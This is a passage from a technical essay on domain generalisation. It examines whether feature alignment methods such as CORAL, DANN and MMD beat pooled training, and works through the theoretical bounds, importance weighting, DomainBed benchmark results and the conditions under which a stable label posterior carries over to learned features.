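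MMD and CORAL are also sensitive to the scale of the features. If a network multiplies all its features by 0.1, CORAL's penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. The label classifier can compensate with weights ten times as large, so its predictions do not change and the domains are no better aligned. This problem does not affect a flexible domain classifier, which can compensate in the same way, or DICA, whose ratio does not depend on the scale of B.

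None of these distances uses the labels, so a distance could be zero even if the features of cats in one domain coincided with the features of dogs in another. In domain generalisation the prediction loss discourages this, because every training domain has labels, but minimising the loss can conflict with minimising the distance when class proportions differ between domains.

### The unseen domain

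All these methods align the training domains with one another. The bound that motivated DANN contains the distance between source and target. Sicilia and colleagues point out that it does not contain the distances between training domains. Lin, Tang and colleagues also note in *Mitigating Both Covariate and Conditional Shift for Domain Generalization* (2022) that aligning the training domains does not guarantee that an unseen domain will be aligned with them.

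Suppose the training domains are sets of photographs that differ only in colour tint. A g that discards colour aligns them perfectly. It also aligns a new set with an unfamiliar tint, but if the new set is darker than the others, g may pass that difference on to the classifier. We could not detect this from the training data. We need an assumption that connects the new domain to the training domains to say anything about it.

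### Domains drawn at random

One such assumption is that all domains are independent draws from the same population, as the patients are in the blood-cell problem. Muandet and colleagues use it in their Theorem 5, which compares the average loss over the whole population of domains with the loss on the training data. Suppose each of the N training domains supplies s examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every classifier of limited size:

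(difference in loss)² ≤ c₁V + S · [c₂(log(1/δ) + 2 log N)/s + (c₃ log(1/δ) + c₄)/N].

V is the distributional variance of the features, S = tr(BᵀKB) is the size of the transformation, and c₁ to c₄ are constants that the paper leaves unspecified. The term with s comes from the limited sample of each domain and shrinks as those samples grow. The term with 1/N comes from the limited number of domains sampled from the population, so more cells from the same ten patients would not reduce it. Since the left side is squared, halving this part of the difference takes four times as many domains.

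The paper justifies alignment with the term c₁V, since a smaller variance V gives a tighter bound. (The printed theorem divides this term by N, but V is already an average over domains, and the proof supports only the undivided term.) However, the bound doesn't need this term for a classifier that looks only at the individual cell. The training loss is then an average over N independent domains, and it approaches the population average as N grows, however different the domains are. Alignment may still help by making the loss vary less between domains, which would make an average over a few domains more reliable, but the theorem does not show this. It also does not show that the training loss stays low after the transformation, which Muandet and colleagues acknowledge they have not rigorously proved.

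The guarantee also covers only the average over new domains, so a model that meets it could still fail at a particular hospital. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and only errors in the rest.

### How many domains are enough?

Dwork and colleagues ask how many random training domains it takes to find a rule that works in nearly every new domain. They assume that some available rule has an error of at most τ − α in every domain, where τ is the highest error we accept and α is a small margin. They do not assume a stable posterior or any similarity between the input marginals. Their method picks the rule whose worst error over the training domains is lowest, without aligning anything.

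The answer depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension, d. The available rules shatter a set of domains if, however we split the set into two groups, some rule has an error below τ − α throughout one group and above τ throughout the other. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the rules can shatter. When d is large, a rule can do well in many domains and still fail in others. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

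share of new domains with error above τ ≤ C · (d log² N + log(1/δ))/N,

where C is a constant. If d is 10 and we want at most 5% of new domains to exceed τ, the number of training domains has to be on the order of 10/0.05 = 200, before the constant and the logarithms. PACS has three.

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for every learning algorithm, including those that align features, though for a slightly larger family of domains and a slightly stricter threshold. Even with a stable posterior, if each domain has inputs that occur nowhere else, and the available rules can label those inputs in any way, no amount of data from other domains determines the right labels.

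The dimension is finite whenever the rules can be learned in a single domain in the usual sense. It is at most on the order of v · log(1/α), where v is the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It can also be very small. Suppose that all domains share a labelling rule and that the probability of each input stays between c and 1/c times its probability in some reference domain. Then no input is more than 1/c² times as common in one domain as in another, so a rule with 10% error in one domain has at most 10%/c² error in any other, which is 12.3% when c = 0.9. One training domain is enough in this case, again without alignment.

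These results concern the worst domain, where pooled training can do badly. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one rule is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while another is never wrong in half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the other half. Pooled training selects the second rule because its average error is only 25%, while their method selects the first because its worst-domain error is lower.

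Dwork and colleagues treat the number of examples needed in each domain separately from the number of domains, and in their analysis the first grows only with the logarithm of the second. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) also treats the two separately. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes a stronger link, in which the examples needed per domain fall in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a fixed minimum.

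The proof of Zheng's law wrongly assumes that a single rule fitted to the pooled data has an average training error no higher than that of separate rules, each fitted to its own domain. In fact, the separate rules' average error is never higher than the single rule's. For example, if two domains have the same inputs but every label is 0 in one and 1 in the other, separate rules make no errors, while any single rule errs 50% of the time on average. Zheng's bound implies that this error approaches zero as the samples grow, so the scaling law remains unproven.

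### Mixtures of the training domains

The other way to connect an unseen domain to the training domains is to assume that it is a mixture of them, which doesn't require domains to be sampled at random. In a mixture, a share π₁ of the examples comes from domain 1, a share π₂ from domain 2, and so on, with the shares adding up to 1. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the training domains.

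Albuquerque and colleagues prove that if every pair of training domains is within a distance ε, every pair of mixtures is too. For an unseen domain in the hull with the same labelling function as the training domains, they derive

error in the unseen domain ≤ π₁ · error in domain 1 + … + π_N · error in domain N + ε.

They conclude that a method should reduce both the training errors and ε. But ε is unnecessary if a domain is a mixture of the training domains, because any rule's error in it equals the weighted average of the rule's errors in the training domains, and so is no higher than the worst of them.

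In the two-input example, input a has probability 0.8 in domain 1 and 0.3 in domain 2. The rule "1 on a, 0 on b" errs 12% of the time in domain 1 and 17% in domain 2. An unseen domain where a has probability 0.5 is a mixture of 40% domain 1 and 60% domain 2, so the rule's error there is 0.4 · 12% + 0.6 · 17% = 15%. Adding ε would raise the bound to at least 65% because the training domains are far apart, but that distance does not affect the rule's actual error.

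Being in the hull is a demanding condition because a mixture of photographs and cartoons contains some of each, not pictures halfway between the two. No mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains pencil sketches, so when sketches are the unseen style in PACS, their total variation distance from the hull is the maximum possible. Researchers still rely on the idea. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization*, use a convex-hull assumption to approximate the real-world distribution with the training domains, and *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) builds on the bound of Albuquerque and colleagues.

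For a domain outside the hull, Albuquerque and colleagues add γ, the domain's distance from the nearest mixture, and a second term for any disagreement between the labelling functions. In the two-input example, a domain where a has probability 0.1 lies outside the hull. The nearest mixture is domain 2, at a total variation distance of 0.2, so the error is at most 17% + 20% = 37%. The actual error is 19%. In a real problem, nobody can compute γ during training, because it depends on the unseen domain's inputs. Albuquerque and colleagues recommend collecting diverse training domains, which makes the hull larger and γ likely to be smaller. Diverse domains also tend to increase ε, but this is no reason to avoid them, because the mixture argument works without ε.

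Aligning the features can reduce γ. If g aligns the training domains completely, every mixture of them has the same feature distribution, and so does any unseen domain in the hull. For a domain outside the hull, g cannot increase the total variation distance from the hull, because every set of feature values corresponds to a set of inputs. Whether g reduces that distance depends on how the new domain differs from the training domains. In the photograph example, discarding colour brings γ to zero for a set that differs only in its tint, but may leave it unchanged for the darker set. The labels must also remain predictable from the features g keeps.

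Sicilia and colleagues extend the argument beyond mixtures. Their reference set may contain any distribution whose weighted average distance to the training domains is no greater than the largest distance between two training domains. The bound uses the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest member of this larger set. However, the condition for membership becomes stricter as the training domains move closer together. Alignment therefore reduces one term of the bound, the largest distance between training domains, but can increase another by removing the member of the set closest to the unseen domain.

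## If the posterior is stable, why not train on the pooled data?

A stable posterior is usually given as a reason to align the domains, but it is also an argument for leaving them alone. If P(Y|X, D) = P(Y|X), the most probable label for an input is the same in every domain. A single rule, the Bayes classifier, therefore has the lowest possible error in all of them, including an unseen one. Merging the domains does not change that rule, because the merged data have the distribution

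Σ_d P(d) · P(x|d) · P(y|x) = P(x) · P(y|x).

Pooling the domains mixes their input marginals but leaves the shared label posterior unchanged. In the two-input example, label 1 has probability 0.9 on a and 0.2 on b in both domains, so it has the same probabilities in any mixture of them. A flexible model with enough pooled data should learn to predict 1 on a and 0 on b without domain labels or distribution matching.

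A classifier that uses aligned features Z = g(X) is still a rule from inputs to labels, so its error cannot be lower than that of the Bayes classifier. Alignment can only help a learner get closer to the Bayes classifier. It might improve on pooled training if the model is too simple to fit the true relation, if data are scarce, or if the unseen domain contains inputs that never occurred in training.

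### A model that is too simple

Suppose that y = x² in every domain, with no noise, and that the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. The best slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. For inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], this gives

slope = (1/4 − 1/2 · 1/3) / (1/12) = 1, intercept = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

The best line is x − 1/6. For inputs spread evenly over [1, 2], the same calculation gives 3x − 13/6. The relation between x and y is the same in both cases, but a line can only approximate a curve locally, so the best line depends on where the inputs are.

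| Line | Mean squared error on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6, best on [0, 1] | 0.006 | 1.339 |
| 3x − 13/6, best on [1, 2] | 1.339 | 0.006 |
| 2x − 2/3, best on the pooled data | 0.089 | 0.089 |

The pooled line has 16 times the error of each domain's own best line, but aligning the training domains would not solve the problem. Reweighting cannot align these two domains because their input ranges do not overlap. If they did overlap, reweighting could give them a common input marginal. The fitted line would then be the best one for that marginal, which may differ from the unseen domain's. If the unseen inputs lie in [2, 3], the best line has a slope of 5. No weighting of inputs between 0 and 2 can produce a slope above 4, because a fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of points.

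Adding an x² term to the model solves the problem. Least squares then recovers the exact relation from either domain, and the result also holds on [2, 3].

### Importance weighting

If the target inputs are available, as in domain adaptation, there is a classical remedy for a model that is too simple. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, trace the analysis of it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

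w(x) = P(x|target) / P(x|training).

If r(x) is again the probability that a rule is wrong on x, then

Σₓ P(x|training) · w(x) · r(x) = Σₓ P(x|target) · r(x),

so the weighted training error equals the target error on average. The posterior has to be stable for this to work, because r(x) must be the same on both sides. Suppose the training inputs cover [0, 2] evenly and the target inputs cover [1, 2]. The weights are 0 below 1 and 2 above it, and the weighted fit approaches 3x − 13/6, the best line for the target.

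Like the reweighting of training domains, this requires overlapping supports and makes the estimates noisier. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which for n examples is roughly

n / (average of w² over the training inputs).

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that, for bounded losses, the same average of w² controls the variance of the weighted loss. This average is 2 in the straight-line example, so half the data are effectively lost. It was 1.56 when we reweighted domain 1 of the two-input example to make a and b equally common, so 1,000 examples counted as about 640.

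The loss of effective sample size can be much larger with many features. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that the weights must reflect every change in the inputs, even changes unrelated to the label. Suppose the inputs include ten independent yes/no features, all irrelevant to the label. Each is "yes" 80% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the target. Each feature multiplies the average of w² by 1.56, and together they multiply it by about 87. Ten thousand training examples then count as about 115, although a learner could have ignored these features.

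Jiao and colleagues therefore first learn a representation from the training labels, then compute the weights from it. If the representation keeps everything relevant to the label, its dimension replaces the input dimension in their error bounds. With 20 input dimensions, a 2-dimensional representation and a smoothness of 2 on their scale, halving the bound takes about 8 times as much data instead of about 4,000 times as much. They warn that a learned representation can lose relevant information, and that the posterior may then differ between domains.

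Other methods weaken the weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes raising each weight to a power λ, where λ = 0 gives ordinary training and λ = 1 gives the full correction. The best λ depends on quantities that are usually unknown, such as the noise level and how wrong the model is. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that capping the largest weights at a suitable level can make the fit converge faster than it does with the exact weights.

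In domain generalisation, nobody can compute these weights for the unseen domain.

### When the model can fit the true relation

A well-specified model is one that can express the true relation, and it does not need the weights. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove this for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters. They fit the model by ordinary maximum likelihood to labelled source data, and show that its excess loss on the target is at most on the order of

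Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

leaving out a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of source and target, which measure how much one example from each domain reveals about the parameters. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, except by a constant factor.

For example, suppose y = βx² plus noise, and only β is unknown. The trace is then the average of x⁴ in the target divided by its average in the source. For a source on [0, 1] and a target on [1, 2], that is (31/5)/(1/5) = 31. Importance weighting is impossible because the domains do not overlap. Ordinary least squares still works, but it needs 31 times as many examples from [0, 1] as from [1, 2].

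Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, but the main version of their theorem assumes a training loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack. Gogolashvili and colleagues study kernel regression, which can be very flexible, and find the same division between well-specified and misspecified models. Weighting changes what the fit converges to, from the best approximation for the training inputs to the best one for the target inputs. The two coincide if the model can express the true relation. Even a flexible model may be unable to express it, for instance if the model allows only continuous functions and the true relation has a jump.

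Gogolashvili and colleagues also cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting the classes affected deep networks early in training, but the effect faded once the networks separated the classes. If a network classifies every training example correctly, its weighted training error is zero whatever the weights are.

### Scarce data and unfamiliar inputs

Even a well-specified model can go wrong when it has few examples. Suppose one yes/no feature determines the label and 1,000 others are irrelevant and independent, with both labels equally common in every domain. With ten training examples, each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is 62%, and the learner then cannot tell it from the feature that determines the label. If 900 of the irrelevant features are more common in some domains than in others, a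 method that discards features whose distribution varies would leave only 100 irrelevant features and reduce this chance to 9%.

This is the best case for alignment under a stable posterior. But the learner also has to find out which features vary between domains, and ten examples are too few for that. It would need many more inputs from the training domains, though these inputs could be unlabelled.

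More data from the same domains does not help with inputs that occur in none of them, and a more flexible model can do worse on such inputs. A quadratic fitted to y = x² on [0, 2] correctly predicts 100 at x = 10. Regression with a narrow Gaussian kernel fits the training range just as well but predicts almost 0 at x = 10, because its predictions approach zero far from the data. Alignment helps here only if g maps the new inputs to features already seen in training, as in the colour-tint example.

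### The universal Bayes classifier

Zhu and colleagues define a condition under which pooled training has the right goal. A problem has a universal Bayes classifier if the best rule stays the same however much one knows about the domain:

f_pool(x) = f_DI(x, m) = f_full(x, d) for all x, m and d.

Here f_pool is the best rule that uses only the input, f_DI also uses partial information m about the domain, such as the words "a pencil sketch", and f_full uses the exact domain. The condition is weaker than a stable posterior, which implies it except when labels tie. It also holds whenever no input occurs in more than one domain.

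Their Corollary 1 states that, when the posterior is stable, domain information cannot lower the best achievable error. This follows directly, since the best prediction rule is the same with or without that information.

Domain information can still help a restricted model. In the straight-line example, a model given the domain can use x − 1/6 on [0, 1] and 3x − 13/6 on [1, 2], which cuts the pooled line's error by a factor of 16. Once the model includes an x² term, domain information no longer reduces the error. Zhu and colleagues prove the general version for classification. The gap between the best errors with and without domain information shrinks to zero as the input-only models become flexible enough to approximate any rule, provided the models with domain information are at least as flexible.

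They tested this prediction on PACS. They used pretrained networks to extract features from each image and trained only a linear classifier on those features. In the version with domain information, the classifier also received an encoded description of the image's style. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Pretrained network | Image only | Image and style description | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
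| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 | 0.4 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 | 0.2 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 | 1.6 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 | 0.8 |

The gain is smaller for the larger network in every family, as predicted, but the larger networks also produce better features, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the classifier's flexibility. The classifier could also make little use of the descriptions. Because it is linear, a description can only shift each class's score by the same amount for every image in that style. Training included only three descriptions, and the test style's was not among them.

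The experiment does not test alignment either. It gives the classifier extra information about the domain, whereas alignment removes such information from the features.

### The DomainBed comparison

Most researchers cite *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* for a direct comparison of alignment with pooled training. In it, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that runs 14 methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Each run hides one domain, trains on the rest and measures accuracy on the hidden one. For each method and hidden domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and the alignment weight w. They repeated the study three times, training 58,000 networks in all.

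The datasets suit the question. In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that the domain probably does not affect the true labelling in any of them except Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits. The table shows percentage accuracy on the five non-digit datasets and the average over all seven. The results use the settings that did best on held-out data from the training domains.

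| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| DANN | 83.6 | 78.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 66.1 |
| MMD | 84.6 | 77.5 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 63.3 |

CORAL did slightly better than pooled training, and DANN slightly worse. MMD's low average comes mostly from DomainNet, where its standard error was 9.5 points, which suggests that some runs failed. Without DomainNet, MMD is less than one point behind pooled training.

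Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat pooled training by more than one point, however they selected the settings. But when they selected settings by hiding each training domain in turn, CORAL averaged 65.0% and pooled training 63.2%. They report that no improvement over pooled training was statistically significant, yet they still recommend both CORAL and pooled training as sensible choices.

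The way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected settings may matter for alignment in particular. Selecting on held-out data from the training domains favours accuracy in those domains, where alignment has no obvious advantage. They also note that most methods can be made equivalent to pooled training, for example by setting the weight of their penalty to zero. A tie between alignment and pooled training could therefore mean that alignment made no difference or that tuning had set its penalty close to zero.

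Averages also hide differences between unseen domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* reprints the DomainBed scores for each style in PACS. On art paintings, all three alignment methods beat pooled training (84.7%), with 88.3% for CORAL, 86.4% for DANN and 86.1% for MMD. On sketches, all three did worse than pooled training (79.3%), and DANN scored 73.5%. Aligning photographs, paintings and cartoons may have removed details useful for recognising sketches, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

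### Stronger baselines and pretrained networks

Later work found larger gains in ordinary training choices. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved pooled training without alignment. It started from a better pretrained network, trained until accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, then retrained on all the data. It also averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. With ResNet-50, the network used in DomainBed, the average over the five datasets in the table above rose from 64.2% to 68.9%. CORAL scored 64.5%, DANN 62.6% and MMD 58.8%.

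These three methods did not get the same improvements, so the comparison does not show that alignment is useless. In a fairer test from the same results, SWAD, another parameter-averaging method, scored 66.9% alone and 67.3% with CORAL. Alignment therefore added 0.4 points to this stronger baseline, while parameter averaging accounted for 3 points of ERM++'s score.

Pooled training has its own weakness when the starting network is already good. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, started from a version of CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with the names of the classes. They also divided the test images by how closely CLIP matched each one to its correct label before any further training. The accuracies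 in per cent, averaged over the same five datasets, were:

| Method | All images | Good initial match | Poor initial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Pooled training | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Pooled training made CLIP worse on average, and CORAL did not prevent this. CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, did much better than either. A stable posterior guarantees that a good common rule exists, but further training on a few domains may not preserve a rule the network has already learned. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that forcing a pretrained network to be invariant could also make it forget useful features.

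Recent work outside image classification is consistent with the DomainBed result. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) compares the methods on speech recorded under different conditions, including wind noise, and finds that neither MMD nor DANN appears to outperform pooled training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the DomainBed result as the direct motivation for a similar benchmark on data that combine several types of input.

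### Are the test domains really unseen?

Pretraining makes all the image results harder to interpret. In the ERM++ study, Teterwak and colleagues took 200 random images from each dataset and searched for copies in LAION-400M, a large web image collection of the kind used for pretraining. They found near-exact copies of 9% of the sampled images from PACS, 8% from OfficeHome and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none from VLCS or TerraIncognita. A network pretrained on such a collection has probably already been trained on many sketches, even if the PACS sketches are held out for testing.

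In the theory's terms, pretraining extends the support, which removes one of the main reasons pooled training might fail. High scores for pretrained networks are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform in a truly unfamiliar domain. CLIP without further training scored 96.1% on PACS but only 19.7% on a set of satellite images and 55.3% on one of tissue images, neither of which had copies in the sample. ERM++ raised these two scores to 48.2% and 93.7%, so labelled training data still matter a great deal where pretraining has not covered the task.

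*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from networks pretrained without labels and testing each trained model on several unseen domains. It also notes that information about the test domain can leak into the choice of settings, even under DomainBed's rules.

Another objection is that some of the benchmarks are too easy. *Localized Adversarial Domain* (2022), which proposes an adversarial method, reports that pooled training does about as well on unseen domains as on familiar ones in some DomainBed datasets, which leaves little for any method to improve. But a large gap remains on TerraIncognita, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras at different sites. CLIPood reached 58.5% there in the 2024 comparison, against 92.4% for training that included the test site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also raised doubts, remarking that anyone who wanted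 to classify cartoons would simply label a few cartoons.

The benchmarks support the practical conclusion that adding CORAL, DANN or MMD to well-tuned pooled training has brought small gains at best on image tasks where one labelling rule suits every domain. They are much weaker evidence about why, because accuracy on a hidden domain does not measure how closely a method aligned the features, or whether the same features still indicated the same labels in every domain. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary w while keeping everything else fixed, and measure both the distance between the feature distributions and the stability of the labels given the features.

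## Does a posterior that is stable in the inputs stay stable in the learned features?

In general it does not. The argument for aligning the features Z = g(X) requires P(Y|Z, D) to be the same in every domain, and a network can break this condition by mapping inputs with different labels to the same features.

### How merging inputs changes the posterior

Suppose the inputs are discrete. To find how often feature value z occurs with label y in domain d, we add up all the inputs that g maps to z:

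P(z, y|d) = Σ P(x|d) · P(y|x), summed over all x with g(x) = z.

The stable posterior allows us to write P(y|x) here instead of P(y|x, d). Dividing by the total probability of z gives

P(y|z, d) = Σ P(x|d) · P(y|x) / Σ P(x|d), with both sums over all x with g(x) = z.

Johansson, Ranganath and Sontag give the continuous version of this formula in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. The posterior in the features is an average of the posteriors P(y|x) of the merged inputs, weighted by how common each input is in the domain. These weights vary across domains even though P(y|x) does not.

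In the two-input example, label 1 has probability 0.9 on a and 0.2 on b. Input a makes up 80% of domain 1 and 30% of domain 2. If g maps both inputs to the same point, the features are perfectly aligned, but

P(Y=1|z, domain 1) = 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.76,

P(Y=1|z, domain 2) = 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.41.

The best guess is now label 1 in domain 1 and label 0 in domain 2, although the two domains agreed on every input.

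The same reasoning that bounded the gap in error between two domains also bounds this difference:

|P(y|z, 1) − P(y|z, 2)| ≤ (largest − smallest P(y|x) among the merged inputs) · (total variation distance between their weights in the two domains).

Here the limit is 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.35, which equals the difference between 0.76 and 0.41. The difference disappears if the merged inputs all have the same posterior or occur in the same proportions in both domains.

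A feature can be optimal for classification in both domains and still fail to keep the posterior stable. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, considers a single measurement X. In the source, 30% of cases are positive, and X is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with mean 1.5 for positive cases and 0 for negative cases. In the target, X is higher overall, with mean 2.5 and variance 1.47, but the posterior given X is unchanged. Suppose the feature g records only whether X exceeds 1.31, the point where a case is equally likely to be positive or negative. This is the output of the Bayes classifier, so it gives the best possible guess from X in both domains. But above the cut-off, 72% of source cases and 85% of target cases are positive. Below it, the figures are 17% and 30%.

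### Perfect alignment with opposite labels

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which the best guess changes too. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A rule that assigns 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere labels every input in both domains correctly.

Now let g add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. The features of both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between them is zero. But the source has label 1 above 1/2, and the target has label 1 below it. Whatever label a rule gives to a feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Therefore, for every rule h on the features,

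source error of h + target error of h = 1.

A learner that does perfectly on the source will be wrong on every target input.

This g does not need to know which domain an input came from. No inputs fall between 0 and 1, so g can rise from 0 to 1 over the source, fall back to 0 in the gap, and rise again over the target. Three rectified linear units, a standard component of neural networks, can compute it exactly:

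g(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 2 max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1).

Another equally simple g would have worked. If g maps a target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1, it reflects the target and the labels match. In each case, the table applies the three-term bound of Zhao and colleagues to a rule with no source error, using total variation as the distance.

| Features | Distance between marginals | Labelling disagreement | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
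|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target shifted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target reflected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shifting the target reduced the distance term by 1 and increased the labelling term by 1, so the bound did not change. The joint error λ in the older bound also rose from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues give the labelling disagreement before alignment as 1/2, because they extend each domain's labelling function to inputs that never occur in that domain. The rule that is correct in both domains is an equally valid labelling function for each, and it gives a disagreement of 0.

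An alignment method that has only source labels and unlabelled target inputs has no basis for choosing the reflection over the shift, because both achieve zero source error and zero distance.

### Two features that fit equally well

In the interval example, g has to fold the number line, but Johansson and colleagues obtained the same failure just by selecting one of two variables. Their inputs are points in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 in the upper half. The source points are spread evenly over the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and the target points over the other two.

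| Quadrant | Domain | Label | Prediction "1 if the first coordinate is negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | source | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | source | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | target | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | target | 0 | 1 |

Each coordinate on its own is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both domains, so either one is a perfectly aligned feature. If g keeps the second coordinate, the rule "1 if positive" is always right in both domains. If g keeps the first, the rule "1 if negative" is always right on the source but always wrong on the target.

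The printed example contains two slips, and its conclusion holds once they are corrected. It gives "1 if positive" as the rule that fits the source for both coordinates, but on the first coordinate that rule is wrong on every source point. It also attributes both the success and the failure to the second coordinate.

The formula explains the failure. The points with a first coordinate of −0.5 form a vertical line through the square. All the source points on this line are in the upper half and have label 1, while all the target points are in the lower half and have label 0. The posterior of label 1 given this coordinate is therefore 1 in the source and 0 in the target, although every point in the square has a fixed label.

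Here, an invariant feature predicts the label perfectly in both domains, but the learner could still miss it. Johansson and colleagues conclude that such a feature is necessary for alignment to succeed but not sufficient.

Neither example shows how often real networks learn the wrong feature. In an early benchmark, the source was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the target was MNIST-M, similar digits overlaid on colour photographs. No image could occur in both. According to Johansson and colleagues, earlier studies had reached more than 55% accuracy on MNIST-M with source labels alone, more than 80% when they also used unlabelled target images, and more than 95% with target labels. The methods that used unlabelled target images had evidently found features that mostly predicted the same labels in both domains, though the theory did not guarantee this.

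### Invertible features

One way to keep the posterior stable is to make g invertible. Each feature value z then comes from a single input x, so P(y|z, d) equals P(y|x).

But an invertible g cannot bring the domains closer in total variation. Every set of feature values corresponds to exactly one set of inputs and has the same probability within each domain, so the largest difference in probability between two domains stays the same, and g can align them exactly only if their inputs were already aligned. For example, inputs that occur in only one domain become feature values that occur in only one domain.

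A low alignment penalty can hide this, because MMD and CORAL depend on the scale of the features and a weak domain classifier can miss real differences.

The same inverse must also work on all domains. In the interval example, g is invertible on the source and on the target separately, but each feature value comes from one source input and a different target input.

Johansson and colleagues suggest adding a reconstruction loss, which penalises features from which the original input cannot be recovered, to encourage g to be nearly invertible. They conjecture that this limits the damage when the relation between inputs and labels is smooth. The loss also works against alignment, since reconstructing an image requires details of its style.

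### Features that keep everything about the label

Invertibility is more than we need. A network can merge two photographs of a cat without harm if both are certainly cats. What matters is that g merges only inputs with the same posterior, or equivalently that

P(Y|X) = P(Y|Z).

Statisticians call such features sufficient for the label. This is the independence condition that DICA pursues.

Johansson and colleagues wrote that the posterior is stable for general domains only if g is invertible. Tasche corrected this in his Theorem 1, where he showed that the posterior given the features is the same in the source and in every covariate-shifted target whose inputs the source covers, if and only if the features are sufficient under the source.

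If the features are sufficient, the formula averages identical values, so the weights make no difference. For the converse, suppose g merges two inputs with different posteriors. We can construct a target that keeps only one of the two. The posterior given X has not changed, but the posterior given Z has moved from an average of two values to one of them. Features that are not sufficient may still work for a particular target, but not for every target.

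The condition that the source covers the target's inputs is essential. In the interval example, g is sufficient under the source because it merges no source inputs with each other. But it does merge source inputs with target inputs, which the theorem does not cover. When the domains have different supports, the features have to be sufficient for the combined source and target data. In the interval example, g does not meet this requirement, because each feature value has label 1 half the time even though each input determines its label.

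Sufficiency also limits how much alignment is possible. Sufficient features must determine P(Y|X), so if their distribution is the same in every domain, the distribution of P(Y|X) must be the same too. In the two-input example, the value 0.9 occurs 80% of the time in domain 1 and 30% in domain 2. Here g can align the features only by merging a and b, which makes the features insufficient, so no g minimises both the prediction loss and the alignment penalty.

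The importance-weighting method of Jiao and colleagues avoids this conflict because it lets the distribution of the features differ between domains. Their error bound includes separate terms for the label information that the features lose and for any difference between the two domains' label posteriors given the features. Both terms are zero if the features are sufficient in both domains and the two domains have the same posterior given the features.

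Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Covariate Shift*, made stability of P(Y|Z) the direct aim. They show that it is equivalent to

w(z) · P(z, y|source) = P(z, y|target), where w(z) = P(z|target) / P(z|source).

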